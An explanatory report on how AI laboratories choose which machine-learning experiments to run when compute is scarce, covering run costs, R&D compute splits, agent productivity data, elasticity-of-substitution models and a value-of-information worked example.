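# Choosing which experiments to run when compute is scarcer than research labor

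## What machine learning experiments are and what they cost

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program gains its abilities by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to this process will help, so they run experiments in which they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Each comparison uses processor time, which the field calls compute. A laboratory's research compute is the processor time it uses for experiments, excluding the final training of the models it releases and serving those models to users.

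This report examines the claim that AI systems can now propose, code and analyze far more experiments than any laboratory has the compute to run, and that choosing among them has therefore become the bottleneck in AI research. If this is true, a laboratory's progress depends less on how many ideas it can code than on how well it chooses which ones to test.

### One experiment, from idea to decision

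Suppose a researcher at a company that builds language models suspects that its training text contains too many near-copies of the same web pages. She thinks that removing them would give a better model for the same compute. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few million in a toy model to hundreds of billions or more in a large one. A training run starts with random parameters and feeds text through the network in batches. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable.

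The quantity that the algorithm pushes down is the loss. For a language model it is usually the average, over all *N* tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

A lower loss means better prediction. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A loss of 3.20 corresponds to a perplexity of about 24.5, the same uncertainty as choosing among 24 or 25 equally likely tokens.

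The researcher, or an AI agent working for her, now writes the code. One part finds and deletes the near-copies. Another sets the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before the run that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each nudge to the network's weights), the number of examples in a batch and the number of layers. Hyperparameters can easily spoil the comparison, because the best learning rate may differ between the filtered and original text. If she tunes it for only one of them, part of any gap she finds will come from the tuning.

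She also needs a validation score, which is the loss on text held back from training. The loss on the training text would be misleadingly low for a model that had memorized it. Her hypothesis complicates this step, because the unfiltered training text may still contain near-copies of the held-back pages, which would make the unfiltered model score better than it should. Before scoring the models, she has to remove any held-back page that has a near-copy in either version of the training text.

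A validation score can be a loss, but it can also be the share of mathematics problems a model solves or of software bugs it fixes, and the choice of score limits what an experiment can be used to test. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training on raw text, and that differences in data and in tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) also affect it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities on OpenAI's own chart, although they were released almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A researcher who used only pretraining loss to test a change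 to those later stages would learn very little. Loss is a reasonable score for the duplicate filter, which changes only the pretraining text.

Then she runs it more than once. A random-number generator sets the starting parameters and the order of the text, and the number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Two runs with identical code and different seeds end with slightly different scores, and this variation is called seed noise. Suppose she trains three small models without the filter and three with it. The unfiltered models finish with losses of 3.20, 3.23 and 3.18, and the filtered ones with 3.17, 3.19 and 3.16. The filtered models' average loss is 0.03 lower, a little under twice the standard error of that difference, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If she had trained only one model each way, she might have gotten 3.18 without the filter and 3.19 with it, and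 concluded that the filter did harm.

She then has to decide whether to drop the idea, run more seeds, repeat the test on a larger model, or pass the filter to the team preparing the company's next release. A larger test is often unavoidable because a gain in a small model can vanish in a big one. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, cites the need to test whether algorithms scale as one reason experiments take so much compute. It also suggests that the richest laboratories may keep to proven methods while poorer ones take the risks, because a failed gamble wastes far more in a run that is many times larger.

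### What a run costs

The usual unit of cost is the GPU-hour, one AI processor running for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 for each. They convert the amount of arithmetic in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), into dollars as follows:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

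Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu put it between 15% and 35% for pretraining. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10²¹ operations takes about 1,100 GPU-hours and costs about $2,200. Cost is proportional to the number of operations, so a run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would take about 11 million GPU-hours and cost about $22 million.

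The table below uses the same price range to calculate the costs of progressively larger runs. The first three are hypothetical. The last uses Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model of early 2025: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors running for 90 to 165 days.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a day | 24 | $36 to $72 |
| Eight GPUs for a week | 1,344 | about $2,000 to $4,000 |
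| 1,000 GPUs for a week | 168,000 | about $250,000 to $500,000 |
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | 86 million to 396 million | about $130 million to $1.2 billion |

The range in the last row is too wide to take literally. Its low end combines every low guess and its high end combines every high guess, and the high end exceeds what Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on all its final runs in that period. Even the low end is more than three million times the GPU-hours in the first row.

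If each of the researcher's six small models needs one GPU for a day, her comparison costs between $216 and $432, and nobody will question the extra seeds. If each run needs 1,000 GPUs for a week, the same six runs cost $1.5 million to $3 million. At the scale of GPT-4.5, repeating a single run would cost at least another hundred million dollars. Running several seeds and tuning the control, which are good practice in small experiments, therefore become unaffordable at the scale where a mistake costs most.

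### How laboratories split compute between experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from figures that the company gave to investors and journalists later reported: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving models and $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Because nobody outside the company knows where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of that total.

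The estimate is uncertain, partly because the investor documents date from September 2024 and so include projections for the last quarter. The amortization period is also a guess, but it matters little. The share of final runs falls to about 8% with a three-year period and rises to about 12% without any adjustment. More importantly, the other nine-tenths includes generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense.

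Denain and Wu later tested whether the pattern was specific to OpenAI by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Both had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and both publish most of their models, so the cost of their final training runs can be estimated.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
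|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family the share drops to about 12%, which they treat as a lower bound. The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations actually performed, because they leave processors idle more often than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

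Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies, though the estimates have wide error bars and three companies are too few to establish a general rule. Decisions about what else to run therefore govern most of the R&D compute budget. It is less certain that the share spent on final runs is still this low at OpenAI, because Epoch AI puts the company's 2026 compute commitments at around $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 level. Epoch AI still uses the 2024 estimate for the split between final runs and other R&D compute.

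### The six phases of AI research and development

Running experiments is one part of AI research, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is an attempt to list all the tasks involved. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to show which parts of an AI researcher's job AI has taken over. Epoch AI compiled more than sixty tasks from the literature and from brainstorming, rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement), and grouped them into six phases. The table gives the phases as OpenAI later summarized them, with the duplicate filter as the running example.

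| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Whether the filter deserves GPU-hours ahead of other ideas |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which model size, which control, how many seeds |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the filter and producing the cleaned text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Launching six runs and restarting any that crash |
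| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Comparing the losses against seed noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Reporting to the team that prepares the next model |

Researchers choose experiments in the Decide and Design phases. These phases use almost no compute, but they determine how much the Run phase will use and what can be learned from it. They also include many of the tasks that researchers describe as matters of taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. Epoch AI divided these tasks more finely than the others because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It calls its ratings subjective and warns that a list based on how humans work might not fit future AI systems that do research differently.

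### What AI agents do in the loop

AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) have moved fastest into the middle of the chain. In March 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported Pachocki saying that experiments that used to take him a week of coding now take AI a weekend, although he would not let it design a complex system. Agents have also become good at rerunning other people's work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later.

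*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the evaluation organization METR, provides a more controlled measurement. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study did not measure the gain over working without AI, and METR set the task's goal in advance.

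In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company noted that its available compute had also grown significantly over that time, so the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the agents.

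OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Without help, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that serves a trained model.

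Agents do much less of the deciding. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases in September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. That is weak evidence by itself, because a decision to use a million GPU-hours can fit into one sentence while the code for it fills thousands of lines. But OpenAI also stated that people still set its research priorities. In the same publication, it named compute as another limit on progress that may matter more as the other bottlenecks ease.

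## Why cheap research labor makes experiment choice the limiting decision

OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and economists and AI researchers have worked out the argument for this in detail. Developing new algorithms requires experiments, which use compute, and the supply of AI labor is growing faster than the supply of compute. If extra labor cannot make up for missing compute, a laboratory's progress depends on how much it learns from each GPU-hour, and therefore on which experiments it runs.

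### The argument step by step

Tom Davidson sets out the first step of the skeptic's argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he rejects the argument's conclusion. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. The skeptic argues that, past a certain point, having more AI systems write experiments makes no difference, because none of them can work out the results in advance. Ideas also get harder to find, so even a laboratory that ran every experiment perfectly would need to run more each year to keep up its pace.

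Compute limits research only when researchers are waiting for it, and for small experiments they often have not been. Researchers at leading AI companies said in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) that the main constraint on a small experiment is usually the time it takes to write the code. Agents that write the code in minutes remove that constraint, so the number of experiments rises until something else, probably compute, runs short.

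AI labor is growing fast. By October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 1.6-fold over the same five months. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI may be adding chips faster than the world as a whole, and an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time.

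AI labor is also cheap only relative to salaries, because agents run on processors that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October at the company's list prices. That would rent about 50 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour, although OpenAI's own computing costs differ from its list prices. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

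Scarce compute does not by itself make experiment choice the limiting decision, because a laboratory can also get more out of a GPU-hour by fixing bugs or keeping its processors busier. Those gains have a ceiling. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining, so even perfect utilization would multiply the work per processor by only about three to seven. Choosing better experiments has no such obvious ceiling, since an experiment that could not have changed any decision yields nothing however efficiently it runs.

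### A formula for the bottleneck

Whether labor can make up for missing compute is a question about the elasticity of substitution, written σ, a number that measures how easily one input replaces another. Economists often put it into a constant-elasticity (CES) production function. With *K* for research compute, *L* for cognitive labor (the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI) and *Y* for the pace of research, the function is

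$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labor. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so adding labor alone cannot raise output past a fixed limit. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is *K* to the power α times *L* to the power 1 − α.

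Take equal weights (α = 0.5) and start with compute, labor and output all at 1. Now raise labor 900-fold and leave compute alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and

$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{1} + \frac{0.5}{900}} \approx 2$$

If compute is fixed and labor and compute have equal weights, 900 times the labor only about doubles the pace of research at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of 30, the square root of 900. At an elasticity of 2, the CES exponent ρ is 0.5 and output rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × 30)², or about 240.

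The formula represents better experiment choice as a larger *K*, because a GPU-hour that yields twice as much useful information counts as two. The table shows the effect of doubling that yield at each elasticity, before and after labor becomes abundant. It includes 0.83 because Davidson's preferred range begins there.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, labor at 900 | Output, labor at 900 and yield doubled | Gain from doubling the yield, labor at 1 | Gain from doubling the yield, labor at 900 |
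|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.83 | 10 | 18 | 1.40 times | 1.72 times |
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 240 | 247 | 1.46 times | 1.03 times |

Cheap research labor makes experiment choice more valuable only if compute is scarce and complements labor, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises almost in proportion to the yield of compute, and nothing else a laboratory can change matters much. If the elasticity is above 1, cheap labor makes experiment choice less valuable, because the laboratory can make progress by adding labor instead.

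The numbers depend on weighting compute and labor equally, an assumption made for convenience. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is 1/α, where α is the weight on compute, so a weight of 0.2 gives a ceiling of 5 and a weight of 0.8 gives 1.25. The formula also treats yield and labor as separate, although choosing an experiment is itself cognitive labor. If abundant AI labor were good at choosing experiments, yield would rise as labor grew, and an outside economist would measure a high elasticity.

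### What five AI researchers expected

The 900-fold figure comes from Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on their own processors.

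Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already backlogged, so extra labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Forethought summarized their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress as 2 to 20 times the current pace. In the formula above, with equal weights, that corresponds to an elasticity between 0.5 and about 0.93. The conversion is rough, but experiment choice gains value across the whole range.

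The researchers disagreed much more about how much more a company could get out of its compute. In the table, the design and scale estimates apply to the experimental part of a project, while the allocation estimates apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible | Better allocation of people and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
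| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 or 5 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | Less than fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than fixing all bugs | About the same as fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster | 5% faster |

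Researchers disagree about how well people already choose experiments. One thought that many people choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another guessed that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, and that abundant AI labor might pick more of its experiments from those few. Choosing better would gain perhaps 15% if the first is right, but could gain several-fold if the second is.

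Forethought recruited only five people, through its own contacts, and it thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five were also guessing in early 2024, before agents could do much of the work in question.

### Davidson's case for easier substitution

Davidson accepts that compute could slow AI research but thinks economists' estimates exaggerate the effect. Those estimates come from the wider economy, where ρ ranges from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, for example, has cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would cap AI progress at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. The full range of ρ gives caps from about 2 to about 100 times the present speed.

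He considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited labor could run experiments at smaller scale, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimize every layer of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His view of the caps leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

Davidson also distrusts the economic estimates because they measure what happens when a firm adds workers, often over only about a twofold range, whereas AI progress would multiply the number of workers by many powers of ten and make them smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganize in days or weeks. He also notes that AI research has several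 routes to improvement, some of which need little compute, such as better software around an existing model, so a compute shortage would have to block all of them to stop progress.

Davidson's argument about how much compute experiments need is the most disputed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the compute and so run twice as many experiments. A skeptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more of these because the largest models grow as well. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the past decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

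That reply has some force, but a growing research workforce may have made up for the missing experiments, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been with more experiments. The cap argument is weaker, since it rests on Davidson's intuition and his conversations with researchers about what unlimited labor could do. Most of the benefits he lists come from choosing and designing experiments better. He and the skeptics therefore agree that the yield of compute matters, but disagree about whether abundant AI labor would raise it. Davidson put only a 10% to 40% chance on software advances increasing effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite compute bottlenecks and without new hardware.

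### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies directly. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the price of renting processors and the compute each company used. If a company minimizes its costs, the elasticity shows up in how it responds to prices:

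$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here *K* is research compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage and *r* the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company buys σ% more of it per employee. Compute became much cheaper over the decade, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

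Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They calculated this by dividing the company's research compute by the compute of its training runs, then multiplying by a constant to allow for learning from smaller runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace near-frontier experiments at all.

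The two results disagree because a single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so much that a frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over the same period. That looks like substitution of compute for labor if the price is measured per operation, but like a need that labor cannot fill if it is measured per frontier-size experiment.

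The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute by company and year, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's later estimate of the share of OpenAI's compute that went into final runs suggests a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because they have in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never varied. Using a fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which by itself produces much of the close fit they report.

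The finding that compute and labor are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so an elasticity of 1 is within one standard error of the estimate.

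Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. Their paper concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A shortage of experimental compute or other inputs could slow this process. The economists combine human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of spending. For example, 1% more experimental compute adds 0.4% to research effort if experiments take 40% of the budget.

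The need for experiments can limit progress even when agents are very capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. They calculate that progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 15%. The gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to agents times a factor that they estimate, from older data, at between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a laboratory would have to spend half its research budget on running agents if the factor is 0.3, and all of it, leaving nothing for experiments or people, if the factor is 0.15.

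A separate calculation, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, gives a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to rise. Two of them also wrote for METR that they did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

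### Evidence from inside OpenAI

Figures from OpenAI give some indication of how scarce compute is there. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models, then its most capable, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. The figures cover only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. They imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of these processors and that total use fell by only about 2%.

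So OpenAI's researchers had other uses ready for nearly all the compute that came free, as one would expect if experiments were waiting in a queue. But OpenAI published only how it allocated compute, so we can't tell how valuable the replacement work was. Researchers with spare processors will usually find something to run. If the replacements were much less useful than the Astra work, the compute stayed busy that week but produced less useful research.

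The other figures come from a survey that OpenAI published in November. In it, researchers said what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

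These answers count against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. A team whose pace depended on compute alone would not give up 30% of it for something that only adds labor. Either labor was still scarce at OpenAI in late 2026, or the agents made the remaining compute productive enough to cover the loss. But the researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute. In a Cobb-Douglas model, that means a 1% cut in compute reduced output about 1.4 times as much as a 1% cut in staff.

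Neither inference is strong, because the question was hypothetical, the respondents had grown used to their agents, and three months is too short for the loss of a colleague's ideas to show. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more useful survey, which would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would indicate the elasticity more directly. A randomized trial that gave teams different amounts of labor and compute would be better, but expensive.

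### What else might run short first

This argument assumes that AI labor is abundant, which the writer Ramez Naam disputes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate the length of tasks AI systems can complete in real laboratory work. According to Naam, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. If he is right, large amounts of agent time may add up to much less research labor than the 11-fold rise suggests. But even unreliable agents can write and launch many more experiments than a laboratory has the compute to run, and their unreliability makes a poor choice of experiments more likely.

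Human review could also run short before compute does. Between January and July, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Work that agents report as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained of AI "slop" that they had to check closely before running it at scale. If every experiment needed an hour of a researcher's attention, a laboratory would still gain by running fewer and better ones, but it would rank them by what they yield per hour of review.

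Other kinds of human help are becoming less necessary. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them.

Data is a more independent constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but they also cite a 2024 study that found most algorithmic progress gets more out of existing data. They think that filtering the text for pretraining is probably a one-time gain, while AI systems may be able to produce more of the data for later stages of training. A laboratory has to run experiments to find out which data helps, as with the duplicate filter, so a shortage of good training data is partly a shortage of compute. The exception is data from the physical world. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to robotics,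 protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where results arrive slowly no matter how much thinking goes into them.

Limited compute for final training runs could also reduce the value of better algorithms. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory has enough compute for a bigger run.

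In that case a laboratory could choose its experiments perfectly and still make no progress. But the pattern may also have arisen because laboratories expected to have more compute each year and so searched for methods that would work at large scale. A laboratory with a fixed supply of compute might search for different methods.

Finally, good ideas may be scarcer than the means to test them. OpenAI's researchers attributed the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. Some of those who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. In a METR trial, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars of agent and GPU time, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements.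 More compute would not have helped those agents much, because they had run out of things worth trying.

A shortage of good ideas affects experiment choice differently from a shortage of data or reviewers. Choosing carefully helps little if all the ideas are about equally weak, but it helps a lot if a few are far better than the rest, as the researcher who spoke of a power law supposed. The variation in the value of a laboratory's ideas therefore matters as much as the elasticity of substitution, but none of these studies measured it.

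## Working out whether an experiment is worth its compute

A lab whose ideas differ greatly in value needs a way to judge an experiment before running it. Statisticians and economists have had one since the 1960s. They start with the decision the result would inform and estimate how much better that decision would be, on average, if the decision maker knew the result. This improvement is called the value of information, and an experiment is worth running only if that value exceeds the cost of its compute.

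### How to calculate the value of information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out the method for people who can buy more evidence before making a choice, such as a manager deciding whether to accept a shipment of parts. The manager lists her possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the payoff of each action in each state. She gives each state a prior probability, which expresses her belief before the experiment. She also lists the experiment's possible results and estimates how likely each one is in each state.

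She then works backwards. For each possible result, she updates her probabilities with Bayes' rule and finds the action with the highest expected payoff. Averaging those payoffs over all the results, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected payoff of deciding after the experiment. Subtracting the expected payoff of deciding now leaves the expected value of sample information:

$$\text{value}(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid z]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

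Here *e* is the experiment, *z* its result, *a* an action, θ the unknown state of the world and *u* the payoff. The net value is this quantity minus the cost of the experiment. A perfect experiment would reveal θ exactly, and its value, called the expected value of perfect information, is the most that any real experiment on the same question can be worth.

Payoffs and costs must be in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other. Raiffa and Schlaifer pointed out that the unit need not be money, and suggested the number of patients cured or the hours spent on research. GPU-hours work just as well for a laboratory that is short of compute. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* treated the value of information as the most a decision maker should pay to learn something.

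### A worked example

Suppose a team preparing a training run of 10 million GPU-hours is considering the duplicate filter. (The numbers are invented.) The team thinks there is a 30% chance that the filter would let the run reach the same quality with 4% less compute, saving 400,000 GPU-hours. Otherwise, the filter would remove useful text, and the run would need 2% more compute, or an extra 200,000 GPU-hours.

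Without a test, adopting the filter has an expected value of 0.3 × 400,000 − 0.7 × 200,000 = −20,000 GPU-hours. Leaving it out has a value of zero, so the team should reject the filter.

If the team could find out for certain whether the filter helps, it would adopt the filter in the 30% of cases where it does and save 400,000 GPU-hours each time. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.3 × 400,000 = 120,000 GPU-hours. The team can rule out any test that needs more compute than that, however accurate it is.

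Suppose a smaller test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the filter helps or hurts. The table shows the four possible outcomes.

| Filter | Test result | Probability | Payoff if the team adopts | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Favorable | 0.24 | +400,000 | +96,000 |
| Hurts | Favorable | 0.14 | −200,000 | −28,000 |
| Helps | Unfavorable | 0.06 | +400,000 | +24,000 |
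| Hurts | Unfavorable | 0.56 | −200,000 | −112,000 |

After a favorable result, the chance that the filter helps rises from 30% to 63% (0.24 out of 0.38), and adopting it is worthwhile. After an unfavorable result, the chance drops to about 10%, and the team should leave the filter out. The test is therefore worth 96,000 − 28,000 = 68,000 GPU-hours. If it uses 20,000 GPU-hours, its net value is 48,000. An exact test that uses 100,000 has a net value of only 20,000, so the smaller, noisy test is the better choice.

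The same arithmetic gives the value of a more accurate test. In this example, a test that is right less than about 54% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favorable result would not justify adopting the filter. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2,600 GPU-hours of value. Moving from the noisy test to the exact one adds 20 points but takes 80,000 more GPU-hours, or 4,000 a point, so the exact test is not worth the extra compute.

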